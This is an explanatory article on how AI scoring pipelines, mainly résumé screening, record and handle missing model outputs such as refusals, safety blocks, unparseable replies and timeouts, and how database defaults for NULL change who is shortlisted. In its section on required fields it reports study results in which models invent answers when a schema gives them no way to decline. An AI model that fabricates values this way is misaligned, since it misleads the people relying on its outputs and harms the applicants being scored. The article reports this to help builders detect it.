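# When a language model gives no answer: how automated pipelines handle missing outputs and how this changes outcomes

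## Missing answers and the language of missing data

Some employers, hospitals and researchers sort people or documents by sending each case to a large language model, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that answers text with text. Ordinary software then acts on the reply. An employer's software might ask the model to score every résumé from 0 to 100, then invite the fifty highest scorers to interview. Sometimes the software gets no usable score. This is a missing output, whatever the reason, and how the software handles it can change who gets an interview.

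Suppose a former soldier applies for a job as a security guard, and the résumé mentions firearms training. Instead of giving a score, the model replies that it cannot help with assessing this person. The software may then drop the applicant or enter a default score. A default of zero puts the applicant last, while the average puts them in the middle. The software could instead estimate a score from other details, such as years of experience, ask the same model again, or pass the résumé to a different model or a recruiter. An applicant whom the software drops may well get the same rejection email as one whom the model scored at 5.

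Researchers who study these models often drop such cases. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked fourteen models whether to advance fictitious candidates to a phone interview, and told them to reply only "yes" or "no". Their software searched each reply for either word, recorded a failure if it found neither, and left those rows out of the analysis. This loses some data when the candidates are invented, but in an employer's system the same code would end a real application. Courts have begun to look at automated screening more generally. Gao and colleagues report that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, whose screening software nearly all Fortune 500 companies use, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

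### Systems made of several parts

A model that scores résumés is usually one part of a larger system. One program extracts the text from the file, the model scores it, another program sorts the scores, and perhaps a second model writes the invitations. Engineers call this a compound AI system because it combines several models and programs, each acting on the output of the one before. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system as a graph in which each node performs one operation on the joined output of every node with an open connection to it. Connections can open or close depending on what has happened so far. For example, one connection might send a résumé to a recruiter if it has no score. If nobody has written that rule, the sorting program still runs, and the way it handles empty values becomes, by default, the employer's policy for résumés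 without scores.

*Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that early errors in these systems can spread from one part to another and compound in ways that are hard to detect. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) measures this difficulty using 150 incident reports. On average, operators noticed a crash after 12 minutes but took 4.2 days to notice when a system kept running and produced wrong results. In one incident, a tiny rounding difference in a confidence threshold made a strict comparison fail, and the system silently dropped 23% of its results. The reports come from open-source projects and a few companies, so the averages are only a rough guide to other systems.

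### Kinds of missing output

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines the request, in words or through a signal that the provider attaches. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, lists five forms: the model says it cannot assist, disputes the question, sets out several views without choosing, answers cautiously with a disclaimer, or gives no concrete answer because it lacks knowledge. Partial abstentions both decline and answer, so whoever builds the pipeline must decide whether to count them as scores. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026), condensing an earlier taxonomy, separates refusals for safety or policy reasons from refusals that reflect the model's limits. A model might refuse one résumé on safety grounds because it mentions firearms, and another because a bad scan left out half the text.

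A classifier block occurs when a separate safety filter stops the request or the reply before the software receives an answer. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. In 77% of cases, the model returned a message that did not comply. In another 2%, a filter blocked the request and the researchers' software received only an error. The researchers then used another model to sort the replies by type, and it refused to classify 0.5% of them. Because every prompt was harmful by design, these rates do not estimate how often a résumé would go unscored.

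Some prompts offer "unknown" as a permitted answer, and some pipelines discard any reply whose confidence falls below a threshold. The resulting gaps may not reflect genuine uncertainty. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that when the "Unknown" option was removed from questions where models had chosen it, the same models answered about 66% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Conversely, Castleman (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found that models do not reliably abstain when they rank equally qualified candidates, so a complete column of scores does not prove that the model had grounds for each one.

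Refusals, classifier blocks and "unknown" answers are all abstentions. Outputs can also be missing because of unreadable replies or technical failures, neither of which involves the model declining to answer. An unreadable reply is an answer in a form that the software cannot convert, such as a paragraph of praise where the software needs a number. In a technical failure, no answer arrives because the connection timed out or the customer exceeded the provider's limit on requests. Paul and Nandy traced 5.3% of their incidents to changes in output format, 6.7% to timeouts that spread from one part to others, and 3.3% to exhausted request limits.

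All five can end up as the same empty cell in the stored data. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, had 19 models label short texts. The study coded outright refusals, hedged replies and off-format output as missing and excluded them all. This rule is defensible when a study reports it, as Törnberg's does, but anyone who later wants to know why the answers are missing needs the causes recorded separately.

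A missing output is also different from a missing input. A model may return an urgency score for a patient whose record lacks a blood pressure reading, or refuse to score a patient whose record is complete. Most of the statistical literature on missing data was written about missing inputs and measurements. *Missing data* (Carpenter and Smuk, 2021) gives the example of a pooled analysis of sudden infant death in which three of the five original studies had no data on alcohol and drug use because their designers had decided not to collect any. The same reasoning applies to missing outputs, because how the gap arose matters in both cases.

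### Coverage and accuracy

Statisticians record missing data with a response indicator, R, which equals 1 if the model answered a case and 0 if it did not. The average of R is the coverage, the share of cases with a usable output. Conditional accuracy is the share of correct outputs among the answered cases, which Wen and colleagues call "reliable accuracy". Total accuracy is the share of all cases that the model answered correctly, which equals coverage multiplied by conditional accuracy.

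Suppose an employer tests two models on 1,000 old résumés for which it knows the right decision:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 1,000 | 800 |
| Answered correctly | 850 | 720 |
| Coverage | 100% | 80% |
| Conditional accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| Total accuracy | 85% | 72% |

A supplier who quotes only conditional accuracy can present Model B as the better one, although it decides correctly for 130 fewer people. Model B also makes fewer mistakes, 80 against 150, so whether it is worse depends on how much harm mistakes do. If an unanswered case does neither good nor harm, Model B is better once a wrong decision does nearly twice as much harm as a right one does good. But unanswered cases usually do some good or harm. If the software turns each one into a rejection, some of those 200 rejections will be wrong, and conditional accuracy leaves them out.

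Coverage varies with the task as much as with the model. In an experiment that changed the names in short biographies, Törnberg obtained about 98% of the answers sought overall, but only 69.6% of those sought from Claude Haiku 4.5. In a second experiment, which changed the dialect of the text, Claude Haiku 4.5 returned 100%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash returned 75.2%, down from 99.8% in the first. Törnberg attributes the low figures to safety filters and refusals on tasks that asked about negative traits. A model's coverage on one task is therefore weak evidence of its coverage on another.

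### Three ways for answers to be missing

Coverage measures how many answers are missing, but not which cases they are missing for. The standard vocabulary for describing this goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin, whose *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) introduced the term "missing at random". Later writers established the three types now in common use. Defining them requires two more symbols. Y is the score the model would have given if it had answered, and X is whatever the software has recorded about every applicant, here the job each one applied for.

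The employer has 1,000 applicants, 500 for guard jobs and 500 for warehouse jobs. If the model scored everyone, the guard applicants would average 70, the warehouse applicants 50, and the whole group 60. Each version of the example below has 200 missing scores, so coverage is 80%.

Scores are missing completely at random (MCAR) if the probability of an answer is the same whatever the job and whatever the score, or P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1). A network fault that loses 200 of 1,000 requests regardless of their content would produce gaps of this kind. The 800 remaining scores are a random sample of the 1,000, and they average about 60. The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* compares this to a weighing scale whose batteries have run out, and warns that the assumption is convenient but often unrealistic.

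Scores are missing at random (MAR) if the chance of a gap depends only on recorded information: P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X). Despite the name, such gaps can follow a strong pattern. Suppose a safety filter reacts to mentions of firearms and blocks 200 of the guards' résumés, strong and weak alike, but none of the warehouse résumés. The 800 remaining scores average 57.5 because guards are under-represented. The employer can bring the average back to 60 by giving the two jobs equal weight, since the 300 guards with scores are typical of all 500.

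Scores are missing not at random (MNAR) if the chance of a gap depends on the missing score itself, even after adjusting for everything recorded. Suppose the filter mostly blocks guards with long firearms experience, who would also have scored highest. The 200 blocked guards would have averaged 79, while the 300 with scores average 64. The plain average falls to about 55. Weighting the two jobs equally raises it only to 57, which is still three points too low, and no one could detect that error from the 800 recorded scores. Carpenter and Smuk stress that it is never possible to determine from the data whether gaps are MAR or MNAR, because the test would need the missing values.

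The classification depends on what the employer records. If the software had recorded each applicant's years of firearms experience, the same gaps might have been missing at random (MAR). Pipelines have an advantage over surveys here because an unscored résumé is still on file with everything the model was given, whereas a person who never answers a questionnaire leaves little information behind. But the résumé helps only if someone records its relevant details as data fields and some comparable résumés received scores.

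Researchers disagree about which type of missing data language models' gaps are. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) groups slow connections, request limits and safety refusals together as sources of MCAR gaps, though it also simulates the other two types. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) reports that 14% to 35% of models' questionnaire answers were missing, depending on the model. It argues that these gaps were in effect MCAR because they probably reflected an item's position in the questionnaire and limits on output length. The MCAR label is reasonable for slow connections and length limits but hard to accept for safety refusals, because safety filters react to content and Törnberg's low completion rates came from particular kinds of question.

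### When the cause can be ignored

Rubin also worked out when an analyst can ignore the cause of the gaps. Analysts using Bayesian methods, or others based directly on the probability of the observed data, can do so if the gaps are MAR and the parameters behind the gaps are "distinct" from those behind the scores. Distinct means roughly that knowing how often the filter blocks résumés gives no information about how the scores are spread. Statisticians call missingness that meets these conditions ignorable. Methods based on how an estimate behaves over repeated samples also require that the chance of a gap not depend on the recorded values, which in practice comes close to MCAR.

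Missingness is called "ignorable" when the analyst need not model the filter, but the word wrongly suggests that the missing cases can be forgotten. In the version of the example where the filter blocked strong and weak guards alike, the missingness can be ignorable in Rubin's sense, yet the plain average of the answered cases is still 2.5 points too low. The analyst has to use the recorded job to correct it.

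The term also applies to estimates about a group, such as the average score of all 1,000 applicants, which an analyst can recover under MAR. But the employer wants a shortlist of fifty, and the average score for guards does not show whether the former soldier belongs on it.

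## Detecting and recording a missing answer

An employer can decide what to do about the former soldier's résumé only if its software detects that no score came back. Most software first checks the status code, a number sent with every web reply. A code of 200 means the request succeeded, and codes of 400 and above mean it failed. Exceeded request limits and server faults produce errors, so ordinary error handling catches them. But it misses many refusals and classifier blocks, because providers often send these as successful replies.

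### Signals from the provider

When a safety classifier declines a request to Claude, the reply has status 200 and a stop reason of "refusal", according to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*. If the classifier blocks the request before any output, the content is an empty list. Another field gives a category such as "cyber" or "bio", or null if the refusal fits no named category. A null will not be filled in later. Harmless cybersecurity work can trigger the "cyber" category, so the résumé of someone paid to test companies' defences could plausibly trigger it too.

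The employer's output format can also cause refusals. An employer who wants a justification for each score might add a field called "reasoning". Anthropic lists such fields as a common cause of refusals in the category that covers requests for the model's internal reasoning, and suggests asking instead for a short explanation or the evidence behind the result.

OpenAI's structured outputs feature makes replies fit a schema, which is the developer's list of named fields and permitted values. Since a refusal may not fit the schema, OpenAI puts it in a separate field named "refusal", so a program that looks only for the score finds nothing. Other markers, such as "length" and "content_filter", identify replies that stopped early.

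Google signals blocks in two ways, depending on the interface. Google Cloud's *Process blocked responses* explains that in its cloud service, a blocked prompt returns a block reason and no candidate answers, while a blocked answer returns a candidate with a finish reason and no content. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists a finish reason for sensitive personal information, which matters for résumés and medical notes. Google's *Safety settings* shows that in a newer interface, a block makes the request fail with status 400 and a code such as "safety".

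| Interface | What arrives | Does an error check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Status 200, stop reason "refusal" | No |
| OpenAI, refusal | A reply with the "refusal" field filled | No |
| OpenAI, content filter | A reply marked as filtered, perhaps with partial text | No |
| Google Cloud, blocked prompt | A block reason and no candidates | No |
| Google Cloud, blocked answer | A finish reason and no content | No |
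| Google, newer interface | Status 400 and a reason code | Yes |

Even in the last row, a program that ignores the reason code will probably log a safety block as a technical failure, because status 400 is also the usual code for a badly formed request.

A filter can also stop a reply partway through. Anthropic tells developers to treat any partial output as incomplete and discard it. Suppose the model marks each applicant out of 20 on five criteria, and the software adds up the marks. If a filter stops the reply after three criteria, an applicant who would have scored 70 might get 41, which looks like an ordinary low score. The fragment is worth logging, but the software should not score it.

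### Refusals written as ordinary text

A model can also decline in plain prose, with no separate signal. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists three common ways to detect this: searching for typical phrases, using a classifier trained to recognise refusals, and asking another language model to judge.

Searching for phrases takes little compute but can be badly wrong. *SLDR* (2026), a paper on protecting models against malicious retraining, counts any reply that contains "cannot", "sorry" or "it is not" as a refusal. That rule would count "It is not clear why she left her last job. Score: 74" as a refusal, even though the reply gives a score.

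Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, checked their phrase patterns for detecting refusals against three human readers on 200 replies to cybersecurity requests. The patterns agreed with the majority of readers on 80% of the replies, but they flagged 50% as refusals, while the readers flagged 35%. Those figures imply 35 false alarms and 5 missed refusals. One likely reason for the false alarms is that the patterns included "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware might well contain. The patterns flagged only 12.2% of the full set of 2,390 replies, so the sample cannot have been typical, and the error rate across the full set may differ.

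Patterns work better when they are written for a single system. *RULE* (2025), a study of training models to forget chosen material, reports over 95% agreement with human labels. But such patterns go out of date. Li and colleagues found apologies in more than 90% of refusals from OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024, but in only 0–4% of those from early 2026. A filter that looks for "I'm sorry" would miss nearly all of the newer refusals. In about one refusal in ten, across all the models in the study, the model never directly stated that it would not do the task. Patterns can also fail because curly apostrophes don't match straight ones, as *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) and *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) both found.

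A second model can detect refusals with varied wording better than phrase matching can. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), which had models edit social media posts, found a model judge more reliable. The researchers asked the judge twice about each reply and counted a refusal if either answer was yes. In Li and colleagues' study, the judge's labels for whether a model had complied matched human labels in 95 of 100 cases.

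A pipeline that needs only a number can avoid much of this difficulty by accepting only replies that consist entirely of a number between 0 and 100. A refusal may then get the wrong label, but it cannot be recorded as a score. Searching the reply for any number is riskier, because a model might write, "I can't assess this applicant, but guards with similar experience usually score about 65," and the software would record 65. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used only replies that were bare numbers because, they argue, a number inside a refusal answers a different question from the one asked.

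A program that searches replies for the word "no" can count "there is no easy answer" as a "no". *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* therefore excluded that phrase and put replies containing both "yes" and "no" in a separate class.

### Fields that the model has to fill

Strict formats solve the parsing problem, but if the schema requires a score and gives the model no way to decline, it may invent a score. This is worse than a parsing failure because the reply passes every check described so far.

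Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested this by asking thirteen models questions that the input could not answer. One input was a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. Each model had to describe how people were reacting, either in prose, in a schema that allowed "insufficient evidence", or in a schema whose required fields had no such option. The table gives the share of replies that invented a reaction, mostly out of 40 trials for each model and format:

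| Model | Prose | Schema with a way out | Schema without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine smaller open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5's prose replies almost always acknowledged that it lacked the information to answer, but it always invented an answer when the format required one. Haiku's 0% came from replying in prose every time instead of following the format, which a parser would record as a malfunction. These models already have successors, and the questions were unanswerable by design, so the percentages do not estimate how often a hiring system invents scores. They do show that a model's acknowledgment of missing information in conversation is poor evidence that it will do the same when filling in a form.

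The type of field also affects whether a model invents an answer. When Usman gave GPT-5.5 a support ticket for a phone call that nobody had transcribed, it invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials, choosing from a fixed list. It never invented a quotation, because that field accepted free text and the model could write that none was available. A score from 0 to 100, like the fixed list, leaves no room for a caveat. *Padding to k* (2026) found a similar problem with lists that have a minimum length, which open-weight models pad.

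Some providers enforce the schema as the model writes by blocking any text that would break it. *ExtractBench* (2026) notes that a model given the schema only in its instructions can skip a difficult field or leave it null, but can't do so when the schema is enforced. OpenAI requires every field to be present and warns that the model may invent values when the input is unrelated to the schema. Developers can at least let the model decline to fill a field by permitting null as a value.

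Some models fill in a field even when they can mark the answer as missing. Usman ran five open-weight models under enforcement with "insufficient evidence" or null available in every field, and the models never used either in the three fields that carried the invented reaction. An employer can test its own system by sending it some résumés with the work history removed and counting how many still receive a score. It would be a bad sign if all of them did.

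### Answers lost after they arrive

The employer's own software can also lose a good answer. This happened to Eriksson and colleagues, who asked GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, to estimate how people in 90 societies would rate 150 everyday scenarios, such as arguing at a party. They asked each question five times. Across these questions and a smaller set about change over time, GPT-5 refused 195 of 82,935 calls, or 0.24%. Another 84 calls returned nothing: 74 requests failed, nine replies hit the length limit and one was empty.

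Because of a parsing fault, the rating column was filled for only 15.6% of the 67,340 calls in the main set and 20.0% of the 15,595 calls in the smaller one. Refusals, failed requests and empty replies could account for at most 279 of the roughly 69,300 empty cells.

The researchers had already used the faulty data to form two hypotheses, which they registered publicly before testing them on other models. They then found the fault and recalculated:

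| Result for GPT-5 | With the fault | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between its estimates and the survey, across societies | 0.209 | 0.27 |
| Spread of its estimates between societies, as a share of the spread in the survey | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Link between its accuracy and how vulgar people find the behaviour | 0.464 | 0.52 |

The main set should have had five ratings for each of 13,468 combinations of society and scenario. Because of the fault, it had only 10,503 ratings, fewer than one per combination. Averages of so few ratings are noisy, and noise alone would tend to weaken the correlations and exaggerate the spread, which is consistent with all three errors. The main conclusions still held, and the researchers confirmed both hypotheses on three newer models, whose data did not have the fault.

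Having every raw reply saved made it possible to repair the GPT-5 data. Every rating in the column matched its raw reply, so a spot check of the filled cells would have found nothing wrong, but a count of the empty cells would have exposed the fault at once.

### A record for every case

Survey researchers have long had to account for people who did not answer. Since 1998, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) has published standard codes for the outcome of each case. It first reviewed more than two dozen existing schemes and found no two exactly alike. AAPOR's *Standard Definitions* (2023) divides cases into completed interviews, eligible cases with no interview, cases of unknown eligibility, and ineligible cases. Every case gets exactly one final code, and the codes for eligible cases with no interview separate refusals from failures to make contact.

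These codes adapt well to a scoring pipeline:

| AAPOR code | In a survey | In a résumé pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Interview | The person answers all or enough of the questions | The model returns a usable score |
| 2.1 Refusal or break-off | The person declines or stops partway | Refusal, classifier block or "unknown" |
| 2.2 Non-contact | Nobody reaches the person | Timeout, exceeded request limit or server fault |
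| 2.3 Other | Another obstacle, such as language | Unreadable reply, or one cut off by the length limit |
| 3 Unknown eligibility | Nobody knows whether the person belongs in the survey | The file will not open, so it may not be a résumé |
| 4 Not eligible | The person is outside the survey's population | Duplicate file or withdrawn application |

The analogy with surveys is flawed in one way, because a survey refusal comes from the person whose answer is missing, while a pipeline refusal comes from the model. The applicant has done nothing, so nobody should read a "refusal" code as a fact about the applicant.

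Under AAPOR's rules for repeated attempts, a refusal followed by unanswered calls remains a refusal unless the person later gives an interview or turns out to be ineligible. The same rule suits a pipeline when the model refuses to process a résumé and the second request times out. If the software kept only the latest outcome, the log would show a network fault and nobody would look for a pattern in the refusals.

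AAPOR warns against mixing outcomes with "action codes" such as "supervisor review" or "maximum number of attempts", which describe the next step rather than the result. In hiring, "sent to recruiter" is a similar code and belongs in its own column, separate from the outcome.

A record for the former soldier might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Final outcome | 2.1, refusal |
| Cause | Refusal in ordinary text, with no provider signal |
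| Stage | Scoring, after successful text extraction |
| Model version | The exact version requested, and the one that replied |
| Raw reply | The full text, with the stop reason and any category |
| Attempts | First: refusal. Second: timeout. Each with its time and model |
| Next action | Recruiter to review |

The stage where the failure occurred shows which part of the system to repair. If text extraction failed, changing the scoring model will not help. The record needs separate entries for the model requested and the model that answered, because some fallback settings automatically pass a declined request to another model. Anthropic's replies include the name of the model that produced the answer and a list of every attempt. If Anthropic leaves a category null, the record should state "none given", since an empty cell could also mean that nobody saved the category. Raw replies often repeat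 personal details, so they need the same protection as the résumés.

These codes also determine which files belong in the denominator when coverage is calculated. Suppose 1,000 files arrive and the model scores 900. Of the rest, 70 are genuine applications without a usable score, 20 are duplicates and 10 will not open. Excluding the duplicates, coverage is 91.8% if all ten unopened files are applications and 92.8% if none are. AAPOR defines six response rates partly because researchers treat such uncertain cases differently, and it asks them to publish the counts behind the rate. An employer that reports only "90% scored" counts the duplicates as failures and does not disclose that 70 people are still waiting for a score.

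## What software does with a missing answer by default

After the model declines to score the former soldier, the next program in the pipeline receives an empty cell. Employers often keep applicant records in a database and query them in SQL, the standard database language. SQL marks a missing value as NULL, which is neither zero nor false. Several database companies now let a query call a language model directly, so one short query can score every résumé, sort the scores and return a shortlist. Unless the query specifies how to handle NULL, the soldier's place on that list depends on the database's default.

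### From an error to an empty cell

BigQuery, Google's cloud database, has a function called AI.SCORE that sends each row to a Gemini model and returns a number. One common use, according to Google Cloud's *The AI.SCORE function*, is finding the ten résumés that appear most qualified for a job. If the call to the model fails, perhaps because the customer has exceeded a quota, the function returns NULL and the query continues.

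A setting called max_error_ratio controls what share of rows may fail before BigQuery cancels the query. The default is 1.0, or 100%, so BigQuery cancels a query on 100 résumés only if all 100 fail. If an employer lowers the limit to 0.05, BigQuery cancels any query in which more than 5% of rows fail and reports the most frequent types of error. That would catch a serious outage, but it could easily miss a problem that affects one group. If guards make up 4% of the applicants and the call fails for every one of them, the query still finishes normally.

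Unlike its competitor BigQuery, Snowflake used to stop the whole query when one row failed, unless the customer had chosen to let it continue, according to its *Error handling for Cortex AI Functions* (2025). Since a change in 2026, most of its AI functions return NULL for the failed row and continue. Snowflake's *2026_02 Bundle (Generally enabled)* shows that customers could try the change from March, had it by default from April, and could no longer turn it off from May. Snowflake rated the impact of the change as "Low", but a hiring query from 2025 that used to stop when one résumé failed now finishes without an answer for that résumé, even though nobody has edited the query.

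The change makes sense because one unreadable file among 100,000 should not ruin an overnight job, but it matters whether anyone looks at the failures afterwards. Snowflake points out that customers can now easily exclude failed rows, and its example of a query over many rows does this by keeping only results that are not NULL. Customers who want to know what went wrong can turn on the return_error_details option, which puts an error message next to the empty value. With that option on, they can also use a helper function to make the query stop on an error, as it did before.

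The ai_query function from Databricks, another data company, still stops by default when the model fails, because its failOnError option is set to true. For large jobs, Databricks recommends setting the option to false. If the model then fails on a row, the function returns an empty response and an error message.

### Whether a refusal counts as a failure

These rules cover failed calls. A refusal often counts as a successful call, so whether it becomes NULL depends on how the database company wrote the function. The companies often don't document this.

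Google documents missing answers most clearly for a function that answers yes-or-no questions. Google Cloud's *The AI.GENERATE_BOOL function* states that the result is NULL if the request fails or if Google's "responsible AI" filters remove the result. The function also returns a status and the model's full response, so the employer can look for the cause. A simpler yes-or-no function, described in Google Cloud's *The AI.IF function*, returns only the answer. Google says this function and AI.SCORE return NULL when a call is unsuccessful "for any reason", but its two examples are an exceeded quota and an unavailable model, and it doesn't state whether a safety block counts as an unsuccessful call.

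BigQuery probably returns NULL by default when a model gives no answer, judging by how AI.GENERATE_BOOL works. Practical GCP's *Deep Dive on ML.GENERATE_TEXT()*, a practitioner's blog post, reports that about 20% of responses from Gemini 1.5 Flash came back as NULL. According to the post, Google's engineers thought safety filtering might be responsible, but changing the safety settings did not fully fix the problem. The model is long out of date, so the figure is weak evidence about current systems.

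Google does not explain what any of these functions does when the model writes a refusal. Since AI.SCORE has to return a number or NULL, a model that would have declined in conversation might invent a score, as GPT-5.5 did in Usman's experiments with required fields. *The AI.GENERATE_TEXT function*, Google Cloud's page on its general text function, describes a result column that holds whatever text the model wrote, so a refusal would presumably appear there with a status that indicates success. The function adds a column of safety information for Gemini models but not for Claude, Llama or Mistral models.

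Snowflake's yes-or-no function returns NULL when it cannot process the input, according to Snowflake's *AI_FILTER*, which does not state whether this includes refusals or safety blocks. Its text function, AI_COMPLETE, has an optional safety filter, Cortex Guard, which is off by default according to Snowflake's *AI_COMPLETE (Single string)*. In Snowflake's example for the older version of that function, a blocked reply comes back as the text "Response filtered by Cortex Guard", which a program that checks only for NULLs would count as an answer.

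Oracle's *AI Filter Function* returns true if the model responds with "yes" and false for any other response, so it would treat a refusal such as "I can't help with assessing this person" as a "no".

| Function | Failed call | Safety block | Refusal in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigQuery AI.SCORE | NULL | Not stated | Not stated |
| BigQuery AI.IF | NULL | Not stated | Not stated |
| BigQuery AI.GENERATE_BOOL | NULL, with a status | NULL | Not stated |
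| BigQuery AI.GENERATE_TEXT | Error message in the row | Result not stated; safety column for Gemini only | Not stated, probably ordinary text |
| Snowflake AI_FILTER | NULL | Not stated | Not stated |
| Snowflake AI_COMPLETE | NULL | Not stated; a fixed sentence in the older version | Not stated, probably ordinary text |
| Oracle AI_FILTER | Not stated | Not stated | False |

An employer can find out how its own system handles a missing answer by running a few résumés that it knows the model refuses and checking what appears in the table. In BigQuery, it can also replace AI.SCORE with AI.GENERATE_DOUBLE, which returns a number along with details of any error. However, Google Cloud then no longer turns the prompt into a scoring rubric automatically, a step it says can make scores more consistent.

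### NULL in filters, averages and joins

Suppose five people apply for two interview slots, and the model scores Amara 82, Ben 74, Chloe 61 and Dev 45. The fifth applicant, the former soldier, has a score of NULL.

A recruiter asks the database for everyone who scored above 60. According to Google Cloud's *Functions, operators, and conditionals*, an operator generally returns NULL when one of its inputs is NULL, so comparing the soldier's NULL score with 60 gives neither true nor false. A filter keeps only rows for which the condition is true, so the soldier is not on the list. The recruiter then asks for everyone who scored 60 or below, expecting to see the rest, and gets only Dev. The two lists together contain four of the five applicants. To find the soldier, the recruiter has to ask for rows where the score is NULL.

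Arithmetic within a row follows the same rule. If the employer scores five criteria in separate calls and adds up the marks, one missing mark makes the total NULL. SQL's averaging function, however, skips NULLs when it averages a column, so the average score here is 262 divided by four, or 65.5. This is complete-case analysis, which drops every case with a gap. The person who ran the query may not know that it dropped a case, but they could find out by comparing the number of rows, five, with the number of scores, four.

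A join combines two tables by matching their rows. Snowflake illustrates AI_FILTER with a query that joins a table of résumés to a table of jobs by asking the model whether each résumé fits each job description. If the answer for a pair is NULL, the result leaves that pair out. If refusals become NULL, the soldier might therefore be listed for the warehouse job but not the guard job, because the combination of the résumé and the guard job's description triggered a refusal. If the guard job's description triggers a refusal by itself, that job would then get no candidates.

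Snowflake's example uses an ordinary join, which drops any résumé that matches no job. A left join would be safer because it keeps those résumés and leaves their job columns empty. But an applicant the model classified as unsuitable for every job would then look the same as one for whom it returned no answer.

### NULL in a sorted list

Employers usually make a shortlist by sorting the scores from highest to lowest and keeping the top few. The soldier's position in that list depends on the employer's database. BigQuery treats NULL as the smallest possible value when sorting, so it comes last in a descending list (Google Cloud, *Data types*). Snowflake by default treats NULL as higher than any other value, so it comes first (Snowflake, *ORDER BY*).

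| Position | BigQuery | Snowflake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amara, 82 | Former soldier, NULL |
| 2 | Ben, 74 | Amara, 82 |
| 3 | Chloe, 61 | Ben, 74 |
| 4 | Dev, 45 | Chloe, 61 |
| 5 | Former soldier, NULL | Dev, 45 |

The model failed to score the soldier, so the soldier's place in each list reflects the database's default order rather than a judgment. Under BigQuery's order, Amara and Ben get the two interviews. Under Snowflake's, the soldier and Amara get them, and Ben loses an interview because of another candidate's missing score.

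A NULL at the top of a list is easier to notice. A recruiter who finds a blank where a shortlist's best score should be will probably ask why, and if ten or more scores are missing, a top-ten list in Snowflake would contain only blanks. A NULL at the bottom is lost when the query keeps only the top rows, as all of Google Cloud's AI.SCORE examples do. They sort in descending order and keep the first five or ten rows. One ranks customer feedback by urgency, so a complaint that the model could not score would come after the least urgent complaint that it could.

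The SQL standard leaves the default sort order of NULLs, which mark missing values, to each database, according to *ID133* on the reference site Modern SQL. PostgreSQL and Oracle's database treat NULL as the largest value, while MySQL and Microsoft's SQL Server treat it as the smallest, according to the same site. An employer that moves its data between databases with different defaults could therefore send its unscored applicants from the bottom of a ranked list to the top without changing the query.

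BigQuery and Snowflake let query authors write "NULLS FIRST" or "NULLS LAST" to set where missing values sort. In Snowflake, an administrator can also change the default for a whole account, so the same query may give different results for two customers. Specifying the order in the query removes that uncertainty, but unscored applicants stay in the ranking until someone takes them out and deals with them separately.

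### Defaults that programmers write

Programmers often write code that replaces a missing score before it reaches the database. If the code finds no number in the model's reply, it might return zero, or it might return 50 because the middle of the scale seems neutral.

A default of zero puts the soldier last and lowers the average from 65.5 to 52.4. A default of 50 puts the soldier fourth, ahead of Dev, whom the model actually scored at 45, and lowers the average to 62.4. Although 50 is the middle of the scale, it is well below what a typical applicant scored and too low for an interview, so it isn't a neutral default here. Statisticians have better ways to estimate a missing value, but these two defaults are common because they are easy to code.

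Replacing a missing answer with zero also destroys information. A soldier ranked last is affected the same way whether the code stored NULL or zero, but an auditor can count the NULLs a year later. If the code stored zero, the auditor cannot distinguish a refusal from a very weak résumé unless someone kept the raw replies.

For yes-or-no questions, the usual default is "no". Code might check whether the reply begins with "yes" and treat everything else as "no", as Oracle's function does. This rule is predictable, and Oracle states it plainly. But an employer using Oracle's filter can't distinguish applicants the model rejected from those it would not assess.

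Software can also rank an item last when the model leaves it out. This can happen with a reranker, a model that takes a roughly ordered list and returns it in a better order. RankGPT, a program that Weiwei Sun and colleagues released in 2023, gives the model numbered items and expects a reply such as "2 > 4 > 1". Its code extracts the numbers, removes repeats and any number not on the list, and then adds the omitted items at the end in their original order. If the model gives that reply for five résumés, the final order is 2, 4, 1, 3, 5. The model may have left out résumés 3 and 5 because it judged them poor, declined to consider them, or lost track of them.

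If the model refuses and the refusal contains no numbers, RankGPT's code returns all five résumés in their original order. The result looks like a ranking, although the model didn't rank anyone. If the refusal does contain a number, the code can change the order. For example, it would extract the 5 from "I can't rank these 5 candidates" and move the fifth résumé to the top.

An omission is harder to undo in a long list. RankGPT normally ranks 20 items at a time, starting from the bottom of the list and moving the best ten up into the next group. A résumé that the model omits in an early group usually stays near the bottom, because the program never compares it with the résumés in higher groups.

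### Failing open and failing closed

Engineers say a system "fails closed" if a missing answer stops the case and "fails open" if it lets the case through. An electric lock that stays locked in a power cut fails closed, while one that unlocks fails open. A bank would want its vault to fail closed and its fire exits to fail open.

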